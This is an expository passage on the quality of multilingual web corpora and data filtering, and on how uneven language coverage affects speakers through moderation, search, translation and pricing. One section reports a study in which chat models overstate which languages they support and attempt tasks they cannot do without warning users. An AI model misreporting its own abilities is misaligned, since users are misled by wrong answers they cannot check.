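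OSCAR was among the cleanest of the four corpora and by far the smallest, and it produced the worst models. In Slovenian, the model went through OSCAR's 0.4 gigabytes about 96 times and CC100's 4.2 gigabytes about nine times. To reduce the effect of size, van Noord and colleagues also ranked the models after only 10,000 steps, when they had repeated much less text. OSCAR's average rank improved to 2.70, about level with MaCoCu and mC4, so its last place seems to come largely from its size. Even then, the cleaner corpora did no better than mC4, and CC100 was still first with 1.40.

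Rankings can make small differences look large. In Icelandic name recognition, XLM-R scored 83.9 before the extra training and between 87.6 and 88.2 after it, whichever corpus it used. In another task, COPA, the model chooses which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or result of an event. Guessing gets 50%, and many of the models scored between 54% and 61%, so the task does little to distinguish good corpora from bad ones.

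CC100's first place is hard to interpret because XLM-R had already been trained on CC100. Van Noord and colleagues expected this to make no difference or hurt slightly, since the model was seeing no new text. After the results, they suspected it had helped, especially as CC100 alone beat a mixture of all four corpora, but they didn't work out how. Training models from scratch avoids this problem. When Artetxe and colleagues did so, CC100 did about as well as the other large corpora but not clearly better, which supports the view that XLM-R's earlier exposure gave CC100 an advantage.

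### Usable text and translation quality

Kreutzer and colleagues found a link between how clean the text is and translation performance. For 21 languages, they had both audit results and scores for a multilingual translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar corpora. They compared each language's score with the share of correct lines, the size of the corpus, and the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences.

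| Measure of the corpus | Correlation, translating into English | Correlation, translating from English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of correct lines | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Size | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Share × size | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Size is a better predictor than cleanliness, and the number of good sentences is slightly better than either.

With 21 languages, however, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance, and so could the 0.32 in the second column. Clean corpora also tend to be large, so the 0.44 may partly reflect size. Like the comparisons in earlier sections, these are correlations across languages that differ in many other ways.

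Noise should matter more for translation than for predicting missing words. For example, Kreutzer's volunteers found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Each sentence is good training text for an encoder that reads it alone, but a translation model learns to produce the Dutch from the English, so the pair trains it to change the facts.

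These results are compatible with the Basque and five-language studies if what counts is the amount of usable text. In both of those studies, the dirty corpora still contained a great deal of it. Multiplying size by the linguists' ratings gives a rough comparison for two of van Noord's languages:

| Language and corpus | Size | Running text | Size × running text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albanian, OSCAR | 0.9 GB | 82.5% | 0.7 GB |
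| Albanian, mC4 | 4.6 GB | 56% | 2.6 GB |
| Slovenian, OSCAR | 0.4 GB | 93% | 0.4 GB |
| Slovenian, mC4 | 11.0 GB | 72% | 7.9 GB |

In Slovenian, the dirtier corpus has about 20 times as much running text as the cleaner one. Going from 93% to 72% clean reduces the amount of clean text by less than a quarter, which is trivial compared with that difference in size.

Fifteen of the corpora in Kreutzer's audit had no correct line in the sample, and a model can't learn a language from a file that doesn't contain it, however many times the file is repeated. Van Noord's linguists found a similar problem in Maltese, where 164 of the 200 mC4 paragraphs were in the wrong language and only 15 were running text. But Van Noord's team didn't train models in Maltese, and the dirtiest corpus they did use, Albanian mC4, was still 56% running text.

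So the evidence that quality hardly matters comes from corpora in which between about half and almost all of the text was usable. To isolate the effect of unusable text, researchers would need to keep the usable text the same and add increasing amounts of unusable text, which neither study did.

### Filtering for models that write text

Developers of generative models have tested filtering on a larger scale. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) trained separate 1.46-billion-parameter decoders for nine languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Telugu. For each cleaning step, they compared two models that differed only in whether their training text had gone through that step, so the comparisons support causal conclusions.

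Part of the work was adapting English filters, since a rule about average word length that suits English would remove good German pages. They tried several ways of setting the thresholds for each language, training 207 models in the process. One method that worked well set each cut-off so that the rule removed the most extreme 10% of that language's Wikipedia. This can go wrong if the Wikipedia itself is dirty. For some languages, their automatic list of the most common words was partly in English because the reference text contained so much English.

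Filtering improved the models in all nine languages. Removing near-duplicates helped in most, but the gain varied by language and had no clear link to how much text a language has.

Language identification mattered as well, and the right strictness differed between languages. Arabic and Russian models did best when Penedo and colleagues kept only pages that the identifier labelled with a confidence above 0.8. For Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 worked best. Even this low cut-off removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili, because the identifier was unsure about most of them. The team settled on a general rule:

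cut-off = median confidence − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

If a language's median confidence were 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the cut-off would be 0.8. With a median of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula would give 0.15, so the rule would raise the cut-off to 0.3.

The Swahili result is the strongest evidence here that noisy text does harm in a language with limited text, because the model improved when the team removed nearly two thirds of the corpus. But Swahili has far more web text than most of the languages in the collection. In some of the rare ones, pages in a larger related language made up over 90% of the corpus. Penedo and colleagues removed such pages in roughly a third of 1,900 languages, using lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. They checked the result by hand in three languages and found precision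 gains of up to almost 30%. They could not train comparison models in such languages because there was too little text and there were too few tests.

The cleaned corpora for rare languages are also narrow. In 1,320 of the collection's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The Basque results suggest that this narrowness harms models, since the narrowest Basque corpus produced the worst encoder.

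Models trained on FineWeb2 outperformed those trained on CC100, mC4 and other multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, models trained on a corpus that specialists had designed for that language alone did even better.

In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from the *UberWeb* corpus. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. The baseline used random samples of FineWeb2 for the other language, which had already gone through Penedo's filters. Using better English text raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, and using better text in both languages raised them by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so better text in both languages would raise a score of 40% to about 47%.

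The researchers work for the company DatologyAI and were testing its curation methods, so they had an interest in finding a large gain. Their curation goes well beyond removing junk, since it includes having models rewrite web pages. Even the languages with the least text in the study, Hindi and Bengali, have 25 and 39 billion tokens in FineWeb2, while the Basque part of CC100 has less than half a billion.

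These results fit Artetxe and van Noord's suspicion that quality matters more for generating text than for understanding it, but they are weak evidence for it. The benchmarks mostly test reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and few of them measure how well a model writes.

A simpler explanation is that these experiments had more text available than they used for training. If a French model trains on 350 billion tokens with or without filtering, filtering replaces a bad page with a good one that the model wouldn't otherwise have been trained on. An Icelandic encoder already goes through its corpus dozens of times, so filtering replaces a bad page with another repeat of a good one. Cleaning should therefore help most in languages with plenty of text, where it is least needed.

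### Classifiers that pick the best text

Newer filters go beyond removing junk and try to select the best pages. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built one on top of XLM-R:

1. They collected up to 80,000 examples of good text in each language, including exam questions, instructions with answers, and conversations with a chat assistant.
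2. They added the same number of random FineWeb2 pages as examples of ordinary text.
3. XLM-R turned the first 512 tokens of each example into vectors, which they averaged into a single list of 768 numbers.
4. A small network learned to tell good text from ordinary text using these numbers.
5. The network scored every page in the language, and the team kept the highest-scoring ones.

For Chinese, German and French, the researchers kept 10% of the pages and trained models with a billion parameters. These models matched the fully trained baseline after about a sixth of the training. For Arabic and Danish, they had to keep 56% and 65% of the pages to have enough text, and the gains were smaller. They stopped at 20 languages because the number of pages per language falls quickly after that.

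"Quality" here has a much narrower meaning than in Kreutzer's audit, which counted any real sentence in the right language as correct. Messmer and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, as examples of good text, and also evaluated the models on MMLU. To check whether test material in the training text explained the results, they removed pages that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test. This affected 0.14% of the French pages, and models trained on the filtered text still scored higher. A model that reads a lot of exam-like text may still do better on exams without being better in other ways.

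They also tested whether clean data removes the curse of multilinguality by comparing one model trained on all five languages with single-language models that had seen the same amount of text in the language being tested. With filtered text, the shared model was slightly better than the French-only one, with an average rank of 1.83 against 2.06 across nine French tests. With unfiltered text it was slightly worse, at 3.11 against 3.00. The pattern held in every language except Chinese. This somewhat supports Foroutan and colleagues' guess that noisy text causes much of the curse, but the differences are small and the test covered five languages rather than a hundred.

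Turki and colleagues then tested how heavily a language's text can be filtered before the model gets worse. They trained a single classifier on text from many languages and varied the share of pages it kept. All the models trained on about 103 billion tokens, so smaller selections were repeated more often.

| Language | Pages kept | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | all | 39.5% |
| French | 10% | 40.6% |
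| French | 15% | 42.1% |
| Arabic | 10%, repeated 10 times | 37.0% |
| Arabic | 20%, repeated 5 times | 37.1% |
| Arabic | 56% | 37.6% |

Keeping only the best Arabic pages and repeating them worked worse than using a larger, less strictly filtered set. The differences are slight, given that retraining the classifier with a different random sample shifted accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 in French, but their direction fits the argument about spare text. Arabic has over 60 billion tokens in FineWeb2, whereas keeping 10% of the Basque text in CC100 would leave about 42 million, fewer than in the Basque Wikipedia text that produced the worst encoder.

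*DAiSy*, a 2026 paper on selecting data during training, shows how strict such filters can be in big languages. It defines high-quality text in French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian as pages that score at least 3 out of 5 on a multilingual quality classifier. Only 1.56% of the pages passed, but that still left 39.1 billion tokens.

### When an uneven encoder chooses the text

A filter built on an encoder has less information about text in languages that the encoder represents poorly, so filtering with a weak encoder could leave the next encoder with worse training text.

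There is some evidence that the encoder matters. Messmer and colleagues also built a version of their filter with fastText, which doesn't use a pretrained encoder. Models trained on the text it selected had an average rank of 7.17 across all tests and languages, compared with 4.35 for the XLM-R version and 8.72 for no filtering (lower is better). Better representations apparently led to better text selection, at least in the five languages they tried.

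Sabolčec and colleagues compared XLM-R with Marone and colleagues' newer encoder, using two English quality classifiers as the starting point. The models trained on the selected text scored as follows, averaged over nine benchmarks:

| Original English classifier | Filter using XLM-R | Filter using the newer encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational value) | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| DCLM (resemblance to good answers) | 41.5% | 40.9% |

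Neither encoder was consistently better. But Sabolčec and colleagues trained and tested these models only on English and the 20 languages with the most text. Both encoders handle these languages well, so the comparison can't show whether an encoder does harm in languages it handles poorly.

For smaller languages, they relied on indirect checks, all with the newer encoder. In eight languages, they had a chat model write encyclopedia-style articles and tested whether the filter scored these above ordinary web pages. It usually did, even in languages missing from its training data, such as Basque, though its scores in those languages were lower overall. For languages outside the 100 largest, they compared the filter's scores with those of three chat models, and the scores agreed to some extent in nearly every case. However, the chat models may understand these languages poorly, and the scores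 could agree because the filter and the chat models both rely on superficial features.

The lower scores matter if a developer uses the same cut-off for every language. With a fixed cut-off like the one in *DAiSy*, a language that the filter scores too low would lose more of its text, even if the text was good. Sabolčec and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the top 10% of pages within each language.

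It is also unclear what the filters respond to. When Turki and colleagues chose French pages with their Nordic-language classifier, which had not been trained on French, the resulting model averaged 41.5%, against 40.9% with the classifier trained on French. The difference is within the range of chance, but the Nordic classifier did at least as well. They can't tell whether it responds to clear, informative writing in any language or just to formatting that good pages tend to share, such as the layout of a Wikipedia article.

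If such a filter relies largely on formatting, it could seem to work even in a language that its encoder represents poorly. It might then favour the tidily formatted but almost empty bot-written stubs that fill the Lombard and Cebuano Wikipedias. A direct test would be to filter the same small-language corpus twice, once with an encoder that represents the language well and once with one that represents it poorly, and train a model on each selection.

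## What the gap means for speakers

An encoder's weaknesses affect people through the programs that developers build on it, such as hate-speech classifiers, search engines and translators. A weak representation of Amharic harms an Amharic speaker only if a company deploys one of these programs, it makes more errors in Amharic, and the errors change what the speaker can post, read or find. Laboratory tests show that such programs make more errors in languages with little text, and Meta has said that it uses XLM-R to look for hate speech. But companies seldom publish error rates by language, so the evidence of harm comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

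### Hate speech on Facebook

In its *XLM-R* announcement, Meta, then called Facebook, listed hate-speech detection as a potential application of the model. On a later page, *investing in technology*, the company says that XLM-R helps it find hate speech. People post on Meta's platforms in more than 160 languages, and XLM-R lets the company use one model for many of them instead of building one for each.

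In November 2020, Meta reported that its AI had found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed from Facebook, up from 80.5% a year earlier and 24% in 2017. It gave part of the credit to XLM, the training method that XLM-R extends. The 94.7% is a share of what the company removed, so hate speech that nobody caught doesn't lower it. Here are two invented languages with the same score:

| | Language A | Language B |
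| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed after AI found them | 900 | 90 |
| Removed after users reported them | 50 | 5 |
| Share of removals that AI found | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Hateful posts still online | 50 | 905 |

Facebook's figure also combines all languages, so the largest ones dominate it. According to an undated Facebook *Community Standards report*, the company's AI looked for hate speech in 40 languages. If people were posting in 160 languages around that time, about three quarters of those languages had no automatic detection. Facebook said in its *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* (2021) that quarterly removals had risen from 22.1 million to 26.9 million posts, largely because detection had improved in widely spoken languages such as Spanish and Arabic.

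### What users of four languages report

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, spent 18 months studying content moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic (the spoken Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia). For the comparative report, *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed users, moderators and company staff.

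| Language | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about being silenced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | 57.8% | about 76% |
| Quechua | 42.2% | 66.4% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | about 61% |
| Swahili | 22.4% | about 64.5% |

These figures don't follow the amount of text in each language. Tamil speakers reported more removals than Quechua speakers, although Tamil has far more web text. The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, and some of the removed posts probably did break the rules. Swahili speakers gave rule-breaking as a main reason for their removals. So the survey shows that removals are common and that people distrust them, but it doesn't show that a weak model caused the removals.

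Quechua speakers also described the opposite problem. Some posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they found that Quechua often went unmoderated. A weak classifier can cause either problem, depending on where the company sets its cut-off. Suppose a language has a million posts, 10,000 of them hateful. A classifier that catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others removes 8,000 hateful posts and 1,980 harmless ones. If poorer representations raise the false-alarm rate to 1%, it removes 9,900 harmless posts, more than the number of hateful posts it removes. The company can reduce false alarms with a stricter cut-off, but the classifier will then miss more hate speech.

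The center also published a study of Maghrebi Arabic, Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024). Thakur, the center's research director, summarised one of its findings in *New CDT research report*, writing that inadequate dialect training data significantly affects the accuracy of automated moderation. This fits the usual explanation for weak models, but the center had no access to the classifiers and couldn't measure their accuracy.

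Many of the errors that Elswah and colleagues documented would survive a perfect encoder:

- Moderators reviewed posts that software had translated into English, without knowing that the originals were in Tamil.
- Platforms did not act on caste-based harassment because their American-written policies did not list caste.
- One company's rules for Quechua went from English to Spanish to Quechua, and some abusive Quechua words had no Spanish equivalent that the rules covered.
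- Tunisian moderators had to judge posts from the Gulf, in a dialect and context they knew less well.

Elswah and colleagues also cite violence in Myanmar and in Ethiopia's Tigray region as cases where poor moderation contributed to harm. Encoders can't explain the Myanmar case, since the mass violence against the Rohingya took place in 2017, before Google released BERT. The Tigray war began in November 2020, after XLM-R came out. XLM-R's training text includes Amharic but not Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, so a classifier built on it would probably have been weak in Tigrinya. No published error rates show whether that mattered.

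### Search and translation

Many search engines use an encoder to turn the query and each page into vectors, then return the pages whose vectors are closest to the query's. If the encoder gives Amharic sentences inaccurate vectors, Amharic speakers will get worse results. In a related laboratory test, a sentence encoder must pick the translation of an English sentence from a set of candidates. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) reports an error rate of 60.7% for Amharic and 7.8% for Arabic, a related language.

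They link this to grammar, because Amharic has nine grammatical features that none of the better-resourced languages in their data share, and Arabic has no such features. That explanation works less well for other languages. Breton has seven such features and an error rate of 83.5%, while Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, has eight and an error rate of 39.1%. Arabic also has far more text than Amharic, which could also explain the gap.

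In a test closer to real search, encoders rank web pages by how well they answer a query. XLM-R averaged 73.8 on this test but scored 63.9 in its worst language, according to results compiled in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021). The benchmark covers mostly large languages, so the ten-point gap probably understates the problem for Amharic.

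*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Meta system that translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. The paper estimates that the system doubles the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well", from about 200 to over 400. Much of the evaluation used Bible translations, which are weak evidence of how well the system would translate a medical leaflet. Other systems can often interpret a rare language but fail to write it, so its speakers can make themselves understood to outsiders but have much less chance of reading outsiders' text in their own language.

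### The price of more tokens

Companies that rent out language models usually charge by the token, so a language that the tokenizer splits into more pieces costs more to use. In Burkert and colleagues' translation study, some tokenizers needed at least ten times as many tokens per character for Khmer and Tigrinya as for English. A character in those scripts often carries more than an English letter does, though, so the difference in price is smaller:

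price relative to English = relative tokens per character × relative characters per message

The Tigrinya greeting "selam" takes five letters in the Latin alphabet and three characters in Tigrinya script. If that ratio held for whole messages, a tokenizer that used ten times as many tokens per character for Tigrinya as for English would make Tigrinya 10 × 0.6 = 6 times as expensive. A clinic that paid $30 a month for an English chatbot would pay $180 for the same chatbot in Tigrinya.

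The developer usually pays this bill, but speakers may pay indirectly through higher prices, lower usage limits, or a service that never launches in their language. Extra tokens also reduce how much text an encoder can process at once. XLM-R accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so if its tokenizer splits a language into three times as many pieces as English, a classifier built on it can process only a third as much of a long post.

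Much of the extra cost depends on the developer's choices, since Google's tokenizer treats languages far more evenly than Mistral's or NVIDIA's.

### Measuring the inequality

The most widely used measure of inequality between languages is a set of six classes from Joshi and colleagues. They measured each language's raw text by its number of Wikipedia pages and its labelled data by its number of entries in two dataset catalogues.

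| Class | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | 222 | 1.0 billion | Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Maltese |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | 28 | 1.1 billion | Cebuano, Hebrew |
| 4, "Underdogs" | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5, "Winners" | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

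Class 0 contains 88% of the languages. The classes give a useful broad picture but are unreliable for single languages. Cebuano counts as a "Rising Star" with a strong web presence, although bots wrote nearly all of its Wikipedia. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022), which re-examines the classes, gives Slovene as an example of class 0, but Van Noord's team had 11 gigabytes of Slovene web text from mC4 alone.

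Later studies have counted models and datasets on Hugging Face instead. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) found that at least three quarters of the class 0 languages had none. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues measured how concentrated models were across 6,003 languages. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has the same number of models and close to 1 when one language has them all. The result was 0.910, the same as if 9% of the languages shared all the models equally and the rest had none. Excluding multilingual models raised it to 0.966, equivalent to 3.4% of the languages sharing all the models equally.

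Speaker numbers explain only part of the difference in how many models each language has. Among languages with at least one model, Occhini and colleagues found that a language with ten times as many speakers had on average about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models. Occhini and colleagues largely credit government support for the good position of small European languages. Their counts show where developers put in effort, but a language can have many models that all work badly.

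Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured performance instead. For each language l, they divided the best published score by the highest possible score to get a utility u between 0 and 1. They then took a weighted average over all languages:

M = Σ u_l × n_l^τ / Σ n_l^τ

Here n is the number of speakers and τ sets how much that number counts, from τ = 0, where every language counts equally, to τ = 1, where every speaker does. Most technologies scored much higher at τ = 1, because they work best in languages with many speakers. Speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, but in most of them its quality was only about half as good as in English.

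The choice of τ also changes which languages developers should work on next. With τ = 1, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish come first, because a small improvement reaches so many people. Intermediate values favour large, badly served languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Oromo. Values near 0 favour small Indigenous languages such as Warlpiri. In practice, money seems to matter more than either the number of speakers or equality between languages. Blasi and colleagues found that the combined GDP of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on that language better than the number of speakers did.

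### Chat models in 2026

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested how accurately chat models report their own language abilities. The study asked five models which languages they support, using 20 different wordings, then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed. It checked the sentences with the language identifier GlotLID.

| Model | Listed at least once | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed in all 20 runs |
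| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |

The lists wrongly include some languages and wrongly omit others. Albanian was missing from Claude's confirmed languages, but Claude translated an Albanian sentence correctly. One published contradiction was probably caused by a fault in the test. GPT-5.4 answered no when asked if it could speak Tagalog, but the question used a database code, "Q34057", instead of the language's name.

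Mukherjee and colleagues grouped their results for longer writing in 141 languages by Joshi's classes. All the models nearly always answered in the requested language in class 5, and their rates were similar in classes 2 to 4. In class 1, GPT-5.4 used the right language 88% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 91%. In class 0, the figures were 74% and 87%. Much smaller models did far worse in class 0, where Llama 3.2 1B used the right language 49% of the time and Qwen 2.5 3B 21%.

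Claude's class 0 score may be close to the highest possible on this test, because GlotLID recognised only 90% of genuine sentences in those languages. But the test included just 14 class 0 languages, all of which already had a machine translation system, and scores would probably be lower in most of the other 2,177. A response in the right language can also have incorrect content.

The models could decline tasks they couldn't do, but rarely did. In translation, conversation, story-writing and coding, they attempted at least 94% of tasks in most cases, and many of the answers were wrong. A user who doesn't know the subject gets no warning that an answer is wrong. Newer models released since this test may do better, but developers would still need to measure and publish the results by language.

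### Languages that are covered only on paper

Kreutzer and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for the false sense of progress that comes from datasets listing many languages whose data is unusable. For example, OSCAR's list of languages included Somali, although its Somali file contained no Somali. Each such file increases a dataset's language count, which is easy to advertise.

Kreutzer and colleagues describe two ways bad data can mislead researchers. If they test models on it, the scores can be too high, and the language seems to need no more work. If they train models on it, the models fail, and the researchers may conclude that the language is too hard for current methods. Either way, people may put their effort elsewhere.

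Language identifiers add to the problem, as Kwon and colleagues point out. Mislabeled text makes one language appear to have more text than it does and is left out of the count for the language it is written in.

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend publishing a noisy corpus with a quality score if some of the text is usable, and withholding it if almost none is. The same approach would work for models. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest separating the languages a model lists, the ones it can write and the ones in which it does useful tasks reliably. By that standard, "supports 1,600 languages" and "understands 400 sufficiently well" are different claims, and Alastruey and colleagues deserve credit for giving both numbers.

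### What would count as fair

*Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines a model as linguistically fair if its loss is the same in every language. Others would choose the model that does best in its worst language, or the one that does best for the average speaker. These rules can disagree. Suppose a company is choosing between three models, with these accuracies in three invented languages:

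| | Speakers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large language | 90 million | 90% | 80% | 45% |
| Medium language | 9 million | 70% | 75% | 45% |
| Small language | 1 million | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Gap between best and worst | | 40 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Worst language | | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Average over languages | | 70.0% | 71.7% | 45.0% |
| Average over speakers | | 87.8% | 79.4% | 45.0% |

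A does better than B on the average over speakers, and B does better on every other measure. Under Blasi and colleagues' formula, A does better whenever τ is above about 0.11. If every speaker made one request, switching from A to B would cause 9 million more errors in the large language and prevent 550,000 in the other two, which is a strong argument for A. The main counterargument is that speakers of the large language have many other good tools, while speakers of the small one may have only this one.

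Model C is equally accurate in every language but worse for everybody, so Choudhury and Deshpande reject equal accuracy as the objective. They favour maximising the score of the worst-off language, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They also argue that when nobody knows how many people will use a system in each language, the model with the highest minimum score is the safest choice, because the worst case is that everyone uses the system in its weakest language.

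Choosing a model by its average score can give a different result from choosing by its score in its worst language. On a question-answering test, XLM-R averaged 65.1 but scored 31.9 in its worst language, while a Google translation encoder averaged 58.1 and scored 49.9 in its worst. On part-of-speech tagging, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and Google's encoder 72.3, but their worst scores were 15.9 and 43.1. Choosing Google's encoder for tagging would lower the average by 0.3 points and raise the worst score by 27.2.

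Judging models by their worst language makes the choice depend on a single score, which may be wrong. On name recognition, Google's encoder ranks above XLM-R by this rule because its worst score was 3.9 and XLM-R's was 1.3, even though XLM-R averaged seven points more. That test uses labels from the same automatic source as WikiAnn, so the lowest scores may reflect bad labels. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking such outliers before applying any rule.

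All of these rules treat a language as one unit, but speakers of the same language can get different results. *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* (Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard, 2022) compared groups by gender and native-speaker status. mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 treated the groups almost equally in Spanish but very unequally in German, which has plenty of text. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering was about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya.

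### Partial coverage, second languages and control

The argument that a flawed tool is better than none is convincing for tools that people choose to use. According to Meta, XLM-R raised the best XNLI scores in Swahili and Urdu by 2.3% and 5%, and nobody would be better off without those gains. A rough translation can be enough to follow a news story, provided the reader knows that it is rough. But Kreutzer and colleagues worry about translations that read well but state false facts, which users may believe without checking. The argument is much weaker for moderation, because the person whose post is removed never chose the classifier.

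Many speakers of small languages also use a larger one, so a Quechua speaker can often search in Spanish. That reduces the harm, but it doesn't help people who speak only the smaller language or who read the larger one poorly. UNESCO estimates that 40% of the world's population lacks access to education in a language they speak or understand. Bilingual people also mix languages within a post, which makes the post harder to classify, and speaking Spanish doesn't protect someone from threats in Quechua. Joshi and colleagues worry that, in the longer term, missing technology could itself push speakers towards the largest languages, but they offer no data on whether this is happening.

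Some speakers may not want better coverage. For the people who posted in Quechua to avoid moderation, a better Quechua classifier would mean closer monitoring. Two thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost content thought that platforms were trying to silence them, and they might reasonably suspect that a better Tamil model would serve the same purpose. Speakers have no say in whether web corpora such as OSCAR include their language, because crawlers collect whatever is online.

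Communities can also want less text. Kenneth Wehr improved the Greenlandic Wikipedia by deleting almost all of it, though this made the language look less well resourced by article count. Researchers in the countries that Elswah and colleagues studied have built their own datasets for particular dialects, often with students and friends as annotators, but many felt that technology companies ignored them.

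There are few examples of speakers running the whole moderation system. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their own language and judges posts by each country's norms. It relies mostly on people instead of classifiers. Elswah and colleagues reported high user satisfaction but doubted that the approach, used on a platform with three million users, could work for one the size of Facebook.
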